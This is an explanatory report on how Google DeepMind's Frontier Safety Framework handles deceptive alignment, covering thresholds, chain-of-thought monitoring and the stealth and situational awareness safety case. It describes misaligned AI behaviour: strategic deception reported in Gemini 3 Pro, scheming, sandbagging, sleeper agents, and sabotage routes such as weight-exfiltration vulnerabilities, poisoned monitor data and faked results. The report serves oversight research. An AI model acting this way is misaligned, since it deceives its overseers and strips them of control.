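# Capability prerequisites for deceptive alignment in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

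## The framework and the ideas it rests on

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's published set of rules for looking for severe risks in its most capable models and deciding how to respond. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough of stealth (getting around oversight without being noticed) or of situational awareness (working out and using the relevant details of its own deployment).

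### Frontier safety frameworks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A frontier safety framework is a company's protocol for testing these models for severe risks and limiting those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and internal accountability. AI companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies committed to publishing one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Each company generally sets the thresholds in its own framework and judges whether a model has crossed them. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google took outside testers' findings into account but made the launch decision through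 its internal processes.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of the framework: 1.0 on May 17, 2024, 2.0 on February 4, 2025, 3.0 on September 22, 2025, and 3.1 on April 17, 2026. Version 1.0 dealt mainly with misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model's help. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) listed the version's domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, and even under autonomy it focused mainly on what threat actors could do with the model. Version 2.0 added the risk that a model might itself work against human control. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0. Version 3.1 introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for significant but not severe harm.

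### Critical Capability Levels and alert thresholds

The framework's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a capability level at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company sets a CCL by tracing the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause a severe harm, then defining the CCL as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to cause it.

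In cybersecurity, for example, Google's researchers studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. They asked specialists what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. A model reaches the cybersecurity CCL when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

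Because a CCL describes a minimum, a model that reaches none should lack the abilities it would need to play a substantial part in causing severe harm. Under version 3.0, Google therefore treats such a model as acceptable to develop further and deploy. (The misalignment thresholds in version 3.0 are exploratory and have no formal acceptance rule.) This reasoning holds only if the company's tests detect the abilities that the important paths to harm require, and if the company has identified those paths, since an unforeseen path has no CCL.

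Google tests its models at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability, so a model could cross a CCL between two rounds of tests. Google therefore sets alert thresholds, which are test results below the CCL that warn that it may soon be reached. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the margin between the alert threshold and the CCL a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay under the CCL.

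When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cybersecurity threshold. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's existing benchmark, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. But it completed none of a new set of 13 harder challenges, which simulate whole attacks, from start to finish. Google concluded that the model remained below the CCL but kept its cyber mitigations in place.

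Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to move the buffer by updating an alert threshold that a model has crossed, provided that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. If the evidence is inconclusive about whether a model has reached a CCL, the company records that it "cannot rule out" this and applies mitigations accordingly. Google did this for weapons-related knowledge in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, until further analysis satisfied the company that the model was below the CCL.

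### Model cards and framework reports

Google DeepMind publishes the full results of these evaluations in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, which are short reference documents for people who use or build on a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has seven pages on topics such as architecture, training data, benchmark scores and content safety, and one page on the framework. A single table row on that page covers misalignment, with two scores and the conclusion that the model had not reached the CCL.

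The 25-page Frontier Safety Framework report on the same model covers the threat models, the design of the tests, the outside testers' findings and some excerpts from the model's reasoning. The report includes the testers' finding about deception but the card does not, so someone who read only the card would see low scores without learning of any behavior that those scores might excuse. The February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. By October 2026 the framework assessment had become one part of a wider document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which also has chapters on training, safeguards and monitoring after launch.

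### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how readily it does it. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open most of the front doors on a street but little propensity to do so. According to Google, Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite combination, since it was inclined to deceive in some situations but lacked the skill to do serious damage by it.

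Capability and propensity need different tests. To measure capability, evaluators usually tell the model to misbehave and see whether it can, so that they don't mistake reluctance for inability. In Google's stealth tests, for example, the model receives a devious objective and has to achieve it without raising suspicion. To measure propensity, evaluators put the model in a situation where it could misbehave and see whether it does.

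Google ran both kinds of test on Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, and the results came apart. In the propensity test, one chatbot played a user with a decision to make and Gemini advised it, while an automated system looked for manipulative techniques in the conversation. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. This was so when the instructions were simply to help the user decide, as well as when they were to win the user over to a particular position. The other test measured efficacy, with 610 people recruited online. Some of them talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them. The rest read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google compared how far the two groups changed their opinions, and how willing they became to donate to a cause or sign a petition. The models mostly beat the flashcards, but Google DeepMind found no statistically significant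 difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor. (This does not show that the two were equally persuasive, only that the study could not tell them apart.)

The newer model tried manipulation more often but was not measurably better at it. Google judged the model against the CCL mainly on efficacy, because this CCL concerns misuse, and the more frequent attempts did not change the outcome. Google said it would keep monitoring the behavior and explore further mitigations. It treats deception in much the same way.

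Google's own published tests for deceptive alignment focused on capabilities and not on propensities, according to a table in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. The evidence about Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to deceive came from the outside testers. In Version 3.0, propensity is among the factors Google may weigh when it judges whether its mitigations are adequate for a model that has already reached a CCL for machine learning research. Below the CCLs, the acceptance rule depends only on capability.

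### Deceptive alignment and scheming

Evan Hubinger and co-authors introduced the term "deceptive alignment" in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They imagined a model that learns a different goal in training from the one its developers intend. If the model also understands that training will change it when it performs badly by the developers' standard, it has a reason to perform well to keep its own goal intact, then pursue that goal once nobody can modify it. Such a model behaves in training just as a well-aligned model would, so its good behavior there is weak evidence about what it will do afterwards.

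Hubinger and co-authors gave three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the present round of training. It must know that it is being selected for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point. The second condition comes close to what Google now tests as situational awareness, so the idea that deceptive alignment has capability prerequisites dates back to the introduction of the term.

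Google DeepMind uses the term more broadly. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, defines deceptive alignment as "the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control". This definition does not depend on how the model acquired its aim, so it would cover a model that acquired it halfway through a task or from the wording of a prompt. It also does not require that the model ever behaved well in order to protect a hidden goal. The rest of this report uses "deceptive alignment" in Google DeepMind's sense.

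Google DeepMind has changed its label for the topic more than once. Version 3.0 has a section on "misalignment", version 3.1 merges that section with the one on machine learning research, and the Gemini 4 Argon report puts the assessment under "loss of control".

Scheming means knowingly and covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Google DeepMind defines it almost identically, as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives". Scheming is a kind of behavior, and it is one way that the risk Google calls deceptive alignment could arise. Deception is a broader category than either. A coding assistant that reports running a test it never ran has deceived its user, but its only aim may have been to finish the job. The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro examined whether the model would deceive a user or developer about its own actions and whether it would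 sabotage research when unmonitored. A finding of "strategic deception" therefore does not by itself show that the model was working against human control.

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Scheming usually takes some planning, and if a model plans in writing, an overseer can read what it writes. Version 3.0 therefore suggests an automated monitor on the chain of thought as a possible mitigation once a model's instrumental reasoning becomes strong enough to threaten human control. Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would serve a goal, including steps that concern the model itself and its overseers.

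Monitoring of this kind works only while the model's written thoughts stay readable and relate to how it reaches its answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google rated 99.98% of transcripts as apparently comprehensible and 99.85% as apparently informative about the output, with no drop from the previous generation. Google also reported that it penalized the length of the thoughts to make the model reason efficiently but, with some minor exceptions, did not use them to compute other rewards. It limited rewards based on what the thoughts said because a model rewarded for safe-looking thoughts might learn to write them whatever it was going to do.

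Google DeepMind inferred from the ratings and the training method that the chain of thought accurately reflects the model's reasoning "for tasks where reasoning is necessary". The qualification matters because, on a task the model can do without writing anything down, the text may leave out whatever decided the answer, and a monitor that reads only the text would then miss it.

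## How the threshold is worded and what it triggers

Version 2.0 of the framework introduced two CCLs for deceptive alignment, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 and Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. Version 3.0 kept their wording, so these levels were in force when Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Version 3.1 replaced both with a single TCL, which is worded almost identically to Level 1 but has different consequences when a model reaches it.

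### Instrumental Reasoning Level 1

A model reaches Level 1 when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, in Google DeepMind's words, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

A coding agent that works inside a company might set out to weaken the software that monitors it. Through instrumental reasoning, the agent recognizes that the monitor stands in the way of its goal. It then needs situational awareness to find out which of its changes a person reviews and which go straight into the codebase, and stealth to make the damaging change unnoticed. The definition joins situational awareness and stealth with "and", so an agent that understood its surroundings perfectly but got caught every time would stay below Level 1. The bar for stealth is fairly low, since the model only has to get past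 "basic oversight mechanisms".

"Absent additional mitigations" means that Google has to judge the model as if it had no special safeguards against this risk. Google can't place a capable model below Level 1 on the grounds that a monitor would catch it. Ordinary safeguards do count, because a model has to get past basic oversight to show stealth. Google does not list what basic oversight includes. If the company's everyday oversight improved, a model might need more skill to reach Level 1, even with no change to the text.

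The phrase "cannot rule out" in Level 1 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to call the model safe, because doubt is enough to meet the threshold. For the cybersecurity CCL, by contrast, someone has to show that the model gives attackers enough help. Google also used the phrase with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but there it described the evidence on whether the model had reached a CCL, whereas in Level 1 the doubt is part of the definition. Google sets no standard for how confident it must be to rule something out, which determines how heavy the burden is. It also doesn't explain how much loss of control would be significant.

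The definition also describes an outcome and contains no test score, so to place a model below Level 1, Google needs a separate reason to think the model couldn't seriously undermine human control. Google tests for the two abilities and argues that a model without them could not cause severe harm by scheming.

The response to Level 1 is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought for illicit use of instrumental reasoning. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it believed this was "an effective mitigation" for use in high-stakes deployments where the model might well undermine human control. In version 3.0, it softened this to "one possible mitigation" that it "may" apply, and the table of levels mentions only internal deployments.

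### Instrumental Reasoning Level 2

A model reaches Level 2 when Google is already monitoring its relevant outputs, including the scratchpads where it writes out its reasoning, but still cannot "detect or rule out" the risk that the model significantly undermines human control.

Level 2 therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. A model could reach it by learning to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, or because the monitor was poor. In the second case, a better monitor could bring the same model back below the level.

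In version 2.0, Google DeepMind made this dependence explicit by describing two safety cases, which are assessable arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. The argument from inability is that the model is below the CCL and so could not substantially undermine human control. The argument from monitoring is that the monitor would catch the model's malicious behavior. Developers should check this with a control evaluation, in which a red team tests the safeguards. Once neither argument holds, Google considers the model to have reached Level 2. Google later used the argument from inability for Gemini 3 Pro.

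Google wanted such safety cases to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". It also said it took no position on how likely deceptive alignment was to arise.

Google had no mitigation for Level 2 in either version and wrote that it was researching approaches. Version 2.0 did state that, for any model that crossed an alert threshold and posed risks that available mitigations could not address, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Google left that sentence out of version 3.0.

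### How little version 3.0 requires

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind describes its whole section on misalignment as "illustrative only". It sets no risk acceptance criteria for the two levels, so the document has no condition that a Level 1 model must meet before launch. It also recommends no security level for such a model. Security levels, which Google bases on a scale from the research organization RAND, indicate how well a company should protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. In a footnote, Google leaves misalignment out of the list of risk domains that its assessment process covers. Google also removed the passage on safety cases and control evaluations for deceptive alignment.

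Google's stated reason for not setting requirements for misalignment is that its approach there is exploratory. But its critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation, added in version 3.0, is also exploratory, and Google still lists manipulation as a risk domain, recommends Security Level 2 for the CCL, and applies the acceptance criteria for misuse to it. Google could therefore have set requirements for misalignment while still calling the levels exploratory.

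The finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the levels therefore had little formal effect. If the model had reached Level 1, the framework would have offered chain-of-thought monitoring as an option and left the launch decision open. Google did run the tests and publish the scores, which is arguably more than the text required.

### The route through machine learning research

The firm rules in version 3.0 that bear on misalignment belong to the CCLs for machine learning research and development. In version 2.0, these levels dealt with misuse, such as a hostile group using a stolen model to build more powerful ones. In version 3.0, Google added that a model with these capabilities might also be better able to undermine human control, and that its usefulness might encourage riskier deployment. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) attributed the misalignment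 risk to such models' potential for undirected action and the likelihood that developers would build them into AI development and deployment.

There are two of these levels:

- A model reaches *acceleration level 1* when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, which Google dropped in version 3.0.
- A model reaches *automation level 1* when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

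Once a model reaches either level, Google must prepare a safety case, and a governance body must approve it before any external or large-scale internal deployment. The safety case takes into account how likely the model is to be misaligned and whether it could get around the safeguards. Google recommends Security Level 3 for acceleration and Security Level 4 for automation, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt Level 4.

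This route covers a misaligned model only if the model is also extraordinarily good at AI research. A model could be very good at hiding its actions and understanding its deployment without having sped up Google's research much. Under version 3.0, such a model would meet only the illustrative levels.

### The tracked level in version 3.1

Version 3.1 merges misalignment and machine learning research into one risk domain and gives that domain a Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Its definition is the same as Level 1's except that the model must be able to "discover", rather than "work out", the relevant details of its deployment. Instrumental reasoning is no longer in the threshold's name but remains in its definition.

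The severity attached to the threshold changed much more, from severe harm under the Level 1 CCL to harm that falls short of severe under the TCL. Google does not explain why the same abilities now indicate a lesser danger. In a note added to their post in April 2026, Flynn and colleagues described TCLs in general as a way to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted five CCLs and two TCLs in the new version. The other TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

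Although the TCL concerns a lesser harm, it comes with more requirements than Level 1 did. When a model reaches it, Google commits to periodic residual risk assessments, which estimate the risk that remains once mitigations are in place. These may draw on the model's propensities, its capabilities and Google's defenses against a misaligned model. A governance body must accept the remaining risk before Google deploys the model externally or puts it to high-risk internal use. Google will apply further safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, if the risk from internal use is unacceptable without them, whereas under version 3.0 it only "may" do so.

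High-risk internal use means use by Google employees that could enable severe threat scenarios. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research. Version 3.0 referred instead to "large scale" internal deployments. If a few engineers used a model to rebuild an access-control system, that might not count as large scale, but it would probably count as high-risk. The new term seems odd, however, because Google assigns the TCL to harm that is less than severe but requires the assessment to cover deployments defined by their potential for severe harm.

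The TCL also lacks several safeguards that a CCL has. Google sets alert thresholds only for CCLs. It runs early warning evaluations to measure how near a model is to the TCL, but it doesn't have to draw up a response plan for any result short of the TCL, so there is no safety buffer if a model crosses the level between tests. Google requires a safety case and aims to tell governments about unmitigated material risks only at a CCL. The TCL has no recommended security level, so Google decides case by case whether the weights are adequately protected.

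No new level replaces Level 2. A failure of monitoring would previously have put the model at a separate level, but whether monitoring still works is now one consideration in the residual risk assessment.

Google reserves its stronger rules for the machine learning research CCLs, where it says misalignment risk may become severe. Their definitions are unchanged from version 3.0. A model reaches acceleration level 1 only after people have used it to speed up AI development, which Google can judge partly from the pace of its own research. A stealthy model that contributes little to AI research therefore counts as a significant risk at most. That may be reasonable if such a model would have few opportunities to do lasting damage, but Google doesn't make this argument in the framework. Its example of security infrastructure also suggests that such opportunities can arise outside AI research.

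### Where propensity counts

The safety cases in version 2.0 did not consider propensity, because they had to hold for a model actively trying to undermine control. Version 3.0 made it a factor at the machine learning research CCLs, where evidence of misaligned tendencies could call for stronger mitigations and evidence of their absence could justify weaker ones. Version 3.1 gives propensity a larger role, but only for models that have reached a threshold.

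If a model is below every TCL and CCL, Google DeepMind deems it acceptable to develop further and deploy. As in version 3.0, this rule depends only on capability. A model that deceived its testers in every trial would still pass if it lacked the capabilities these levels describe. Google DeepMind does consider propensities earlier, when it identifies which risks to look for, and its safety practices outside the framework could still catch the deception.

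The rule for updated models also depends on capability. When a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, Google looks into whether it needs a full assessment. An update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable would not by itself call for one.

At the TCL, Google can accept the risk of deployment on either of two grounds:

- Mitigations have brought the risk of significant harm down to an acceptable level. Evidence about propensities can count toward this judgment.
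- The model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that misalignment would need to create a material risk of significant harm. In this case Google does not also have to show that its mitigations are adequate.

Google must adequately secure the weights either way. At the machine learning research CCLs, a finding about propensity is no longer enough by itself, and Google has to show that its mitigations work.

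Google may deploy a model below those CCLs if it lacks either the ability or the inclination to undermine human control. This makes sense in principle, because a model needs both to do deliberate harm. But Google would need to establish that the inclination is absent only for a model at the TCL, which by definition may be able to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. Such a model might behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Hubinger and co-authors made a similar point about training in 2019. Google does not specify what evidence would show that dangerous propensities are very unlikely.

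Version 3.1 would not have changed the outcome for Gemini 3 Pro if Google had again placed the model below the threshold. The outside testers' finding about strategic deception would have counted against the model only if it had reached the TCL. Google has since applied the new rules to Gemini 4 Argon.

The table compares how the three versions treat misalignment.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
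| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold for stealth and situational awareness | Levels 1 and 2 (CCLs) | Levels 1 and 2 (CCLs), "illustrative only" | One TCL |
| Response | Chain-of-thought monitoring at Level 1, research at Level 2 | Optional monitoring at Level 1, research at Level 2 | Periodic residual risk assessments, with more safeguards if needed |
| Condition for accepting the risk at the threshold | Safety case, as a future approach | None | Adequate mitigations or very unlikely dangerous propensities, plus adequate security |
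| Recommended security level | None | None | None |
| Machine learning research CCLs | Cover misuse | Also cover misalignment | Mark where misalignment risk may become severe |
| Role of propensity | None: the safety case assumes a hostile model | A factor at the research CCLs | A factor at the TCL and research CCLs, and can suffice at the TCL |

### Outside assessments of version 3.1

Outside reviewers welcomed the broader coverage but found the thresholds too loose. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, argued in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that TCLs help the company manage risks before they become severe, and recommended that other companies consider something similar. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, counted the framework's coverage of misalignment and internal deployment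 as progress. The panel still gave Google DeepMind's safety framework a C, below Anthropic's B- and OpenAI's C+.

The GovAI post called the definition of the stealth TCL "notably vague" and objected that Google does not specify which evaluations it would use to decide whether a model has reached it. The author thought this was arguably the most important TCL to get right. Google had already published tests of stealth and situational awareness, but the framework does not commit the company to those tests or to any passing score, so it could change either without changing the threshold.

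The Future of Life Institute also found that Google DeepMind's framework does not describe significant or severe harm in detail, in numbers or in words. OpenAI's framework, by comparison, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The distinction matters for misalignment because Google must make a safety case for severe risks but only a residual risk assessment for significant ones.

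Both assessments criticized the governance arrangements. Version 2.0 named three councils that might approve a response plan, including Google's AGI Safety Council, while version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI post noted that a reader can't tell who has the power to block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, and the Future of Life Institute found no provision for an internal or external audit. This matters for the TCL because Google itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whether security is adequate and whether dangerous propensities are very unlikely. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

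One of the Institute's reviewers went further, judging that Google had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. This slightly overstates the commitment in version 2.0, under which a response plan "may involve" a hold on deployment or development. Under version 3.1, Google still cannot deploy a model externally, or use it for high-risk work internally, until a governance body accepts the risk. But it does not have to halt further development when deployment mitigations fall short, at either the TCL or the machine learning research CCLs.

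## Why stealth and situational awareness are treated as prerequisites

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to do severe harm by scheming. They make an inability safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, of the kind that version 2.0 of the framework describes.

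### The claims and their evidence

Phuong and colleagues present the safety case as a tree of claims. The top claim is that a particular model, in a particular deployment, could not cause severe harm even with misaligned goals. Two claims support it. The first is that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness to cause such harm. The second is that this model lacks at least one of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe the evidence that the Google researchers attach to each part:

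| Claim | Evidence offered |
| --- | --- |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Threat modeling, examples and a comparison with human employees |
| Severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness | Expert consensus |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Worse results than people on stealth tasks |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Failure on situational awareness tasks |

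Only the last two claims are based on tests. Better tests could make Google surer of what Gemini can do, but they would not show that severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness. Google bases that claim on reasoning about how sabotage would happen, and the outside reviewers found its evidence thin.

The case covers the model's use inside the company. Phuong and colleagues expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months, so Gemini 3 Pro, which followed in November, needed its own test results. They did not define severe harm. A Google DeepMind paper from the previous month, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but leaves the exact threshold open.

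### The logic

Let H mean that the model causes severe harm through scheming, S that it has top human-level stealth, and A that it has at least basic situational awareness. The argument is then:

- Premise 1: H → (S ∧ A)
- Premise 2: ¬S ∨ ¬A
- Conclusion: ¬H

Severe harm through scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness, and the model lacks at least one of them, so it cannot cause that harm.

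Google therefore needs to show only that one ability is missing. If it shows that both are missing, it has two arguments for the same conclusion, and the conclusion is wrong only if both fail. Suppose each argument had a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance that both failed would be 1%. But they probably aren't independent. If Google's testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities, for example, they would have underestimated both stealth and situational awareness, and the chance that both arguments failed could be as high as 10%.

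A model could also gain either stealth or situational awareness before the other. Google could then still rely on the model lacking the second ability, but it would no longer have the absence of the first as a backup.

### Three kinds of sabotage

Phuong and colleagues consider three ways in which a scheming model could do severe harm from inside a company: code sabotage, research sabotage and decision sabotage. The harm from each might be indirect and come much later. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) described close counterparts six months earlier, with examples that help show what each would involve.

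In *code sabotage*, a model that writes software introduces a deliberate flaw. Balesni and colleagues give two examples: a vulnerability that makes it easier to copy a model's weights out of the company, and poisoned training data for a safety monitor. The model needs situational awareness to work out which of the many files it edits affect its own oversight. It needs stealth because a reviewer who recognizes the change as sabotage will reject it and probably investigate what else the model has written.

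*Research sabotage* means corrupting the company's research, especially its safety research. A model might fake evaluation results or leave negative findings out of a report. To choose a worthwhile target, it has to work out which experiments affect how people will control it or its successors. The false result then has to hold up when colleagues question it or try to repeat the experiment, or at least look like an honest mistake.

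In *decision sabotage*, the model gives slanted advice to someone with power. For example, it might persuade a company's leaders to relax safety testing. The model must identify who makes the decision and what depends on it. It must also hide the slant, since leaders who noticed it would stop trusting the advice.

*Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, a July 2025 post by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that a model has to understand its deployment to choose a strategy that works, and has to carry out that strategy "while appearing aligned and trustworthy". This reasoning is convincing for a long campaign of sabotage, because a single discovery would end it. It is less convincing for decision sabotage, because a sufficiently persuasive model might openly persuade people to weaken safeguards. A model also needs less situational awareness when someone gives it the relevant facts,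 for example by pasting a description of the monitoring system into its prompt.

### How much of each ability

Phuong and colleagues think a dangerous model would need only a "basic" level of situational awareness, although they don't define this exactly. They divide the ability into knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to pursue a goal, and seeking out new information. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much situational awareness such a model would need, and which kind.

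The bar for stealth is much higher. Phuong and colleagues put top human-level stealth at the 95th percentile of human ability, so a model would have to be better at evading oversight than about 19 people in 20. They derive this bar from a comparison with employees:

1. Companies already oversee their staff through measures such as code review and security monitoring. Historically, this has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company.
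2. Companies will oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee people.
3. An AI system is enough like a person that the same oversight will work on it.
4. A misaligned AI system would therefore need the stealth of a highly skilled person to cause severe harm.

The historical record in step 1 reflects what employees wanted to do as well as what they could do. Most people don't want to sabotage their employer. Barrett and colleagues put Google's workforce at about 185,000, and 5% of that is more than 9,000 people. If severe sabotage is rare at Google, this may be because so few of those people would ever try it, in which case the record is weak evidence of how well code review would stop someone who did. The safety case is supposed to hold for a model with harmful goals, so the fair comparison is with employees who set out to do damage, and there are far fewer of them to learn from.

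The reliance on oversight also makes this an unusual kind of inability argument. Balesni and colleagues distinguish three:

- *Scheming inability*: the model cannot come up with scheming as a strategy and carry it out.
- *Harm inability*: the model could scheme but could not cause catastrophic harm, even if nobody tried to stop it.
- *Harm control*: the model might cause such harm if left alone, but its developers have shown, by having a red team attack their safeguards, that the safeguards would stop it.

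Google calls its case a scheming inability case, yet the July 2025 post accepts that earlier research had found some signs of basic scheming ability in models. The case rules out only scheming good enough to cause severe harm without ordinary oversight catching it. The argument is therefore close to a harm control argument, but it doesn't include red-teaming of that oversight.

### The assumptions that the authors state

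Phuong and colleagues name several ways in which the comparison with employees could fail:

- A model might have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code too complex for reviewers to understand, and get a harmful change through without much stealth.
- It might act too fast for people to respond.
- It might have more opportunities to do harm than any employee has.
- Reviewers might check its work less carefully than a person's, especially if AI systems produce code in very large volumes.
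- Companies might choose weaker oversight because it is cheaper.

All five would lower the amount of stealth a model needs, so if the 95th percentile is wrong for these reasons, it is too high. Several of the five become more likely as a company uses more AI agents. For example, an engineer who used to review ten changes a day from colleagues might receive a hundred from agents and have a tenth of the time for each.

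The paper describes these objections as important but predicts that the safety case will hold in the near future. The July 2025 post adds that Google will have to reassess the case if oversight in real deployments differs from what the case assumes. The paper also lists possible faults in its tests, including that the tasks might be too narrow or a model might underperform on purpose.

Balesni and colleagues also assume that the model comes up with the harmful plan itself. A person with access to the training process could instead train a model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, as researchers did in 2024 with models they called "sleeper agents". Such a model would need little understanding of its situation, because the person would have done the planning. Balesni and colleagues don't count this as scheming, but they think a complete safety case should address it,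 for instance by showing that nobody could have tampered with the training data.

### The framework's lower bar

The framework, by contrast, defines stealth only as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", without a percentile or any other comparison with people.

The two bars would be equivalent if basic oversight meant everything a company ordinarily does to supervise its staff, and if this stopped everyone below the 95th percentile. But basic oversight might mean something weaker, such as a quick look by one reviewer and a simple automated filter. A model as stealthy as a person at the 80th percentile might get past these but not past a company's full set of controls. By the safety case's reasoning, this model could not cause severe harm, even though it would already have the kind of stealth that the framework's threshold describes.

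Google can't place a model below the framework's threshold just by showing that it is less stealthy than the 95th percentile. It must also argue that stealth below that level isn't enough to undermine human control.

This gap closes if the phrase about basic oversight describes the type of ability and "enough" in the threshold refers to the amount, which the safety case could then supply. That reading is possible, but "basic" would be an odd word for oversight that 19 people in 20 fail to get past.

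Version 3.1 makes the mismatch harder to explain away. Phuong and colleagues argued only that a model below their bar could not cause severe harm, but Google DeepMind now ties the TCL to harm that is significant but less than severe. A moderately cunning employee might well do significant damage before anyone noticed. To use the same argument for the TCL, Google DeepMind has to lower the bar for stealth or explain why lesser harm would take just as much skill.

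The two documents are closer on situational awareness, since finding out and using relevant details of the deployment is roughly what Phuong and colleagues mean by the basic level.

### Earlier accounts, which included goals

Researchers had listed prerequisites for scheming before Google did, but their lists also covered the model's goals. One of the three conditions Hubinger and co-authors set in 2019 was that the model have a goal extending beyond the current round of training.

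They illustrated this with an agent on a small grid. Its developers train it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. The developers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the remaining three, so deception gets it three visits to B instead of one.

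An agent that had the same knowledge but cared only about the current run would go straight to B and reveal its goal. A test of abilities could not distinguish the two agents, because they know the same things.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defined a schemer more narrowly, as a model that understands how its developers are training it and deliberately scores well in training to help itself or other AI systems gain power later. Such a model usually has goals that reach beyond the "episode", the period over which training rewards or penalizes the results of its actions. Carlsmith compared models that game their training to employees who aim for good performance reviews, either because they enjoy good reviews or because they want a raise. Only a model that wants good scores as a means to power is a schemer.

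Neither account lists stealth as a separate condition. A model that behaves well throughout training has done nothing it needs to hide, and if it later reaches a position where people can no longer stop it, it can act openly. In Google's three kinds of sabotage, by contrast, the model works under supervision the whole time, so it has to keep hiding what it does. For the safety case to cover a model that waits for such a position, ordinary oversight must be enough to keep the model from ever reaching it. That is a reasonable assumption about a coding assistant with limited permissions, but less so about an agent that runs the company's access controls.

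### Why Google left goals out

Balesni and colleagues, who included David Lindner, later a co-author of Google's safety case, broke the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

The middle factor is the probability that a model that can scheme will scheme. It depends on the model's goals, and Balesni and colleagues thought no safety case could yet rest mainly on showing that this probability was low. Researchers had not agreed on how to make a strong argument of that kind, or whether one was possible.

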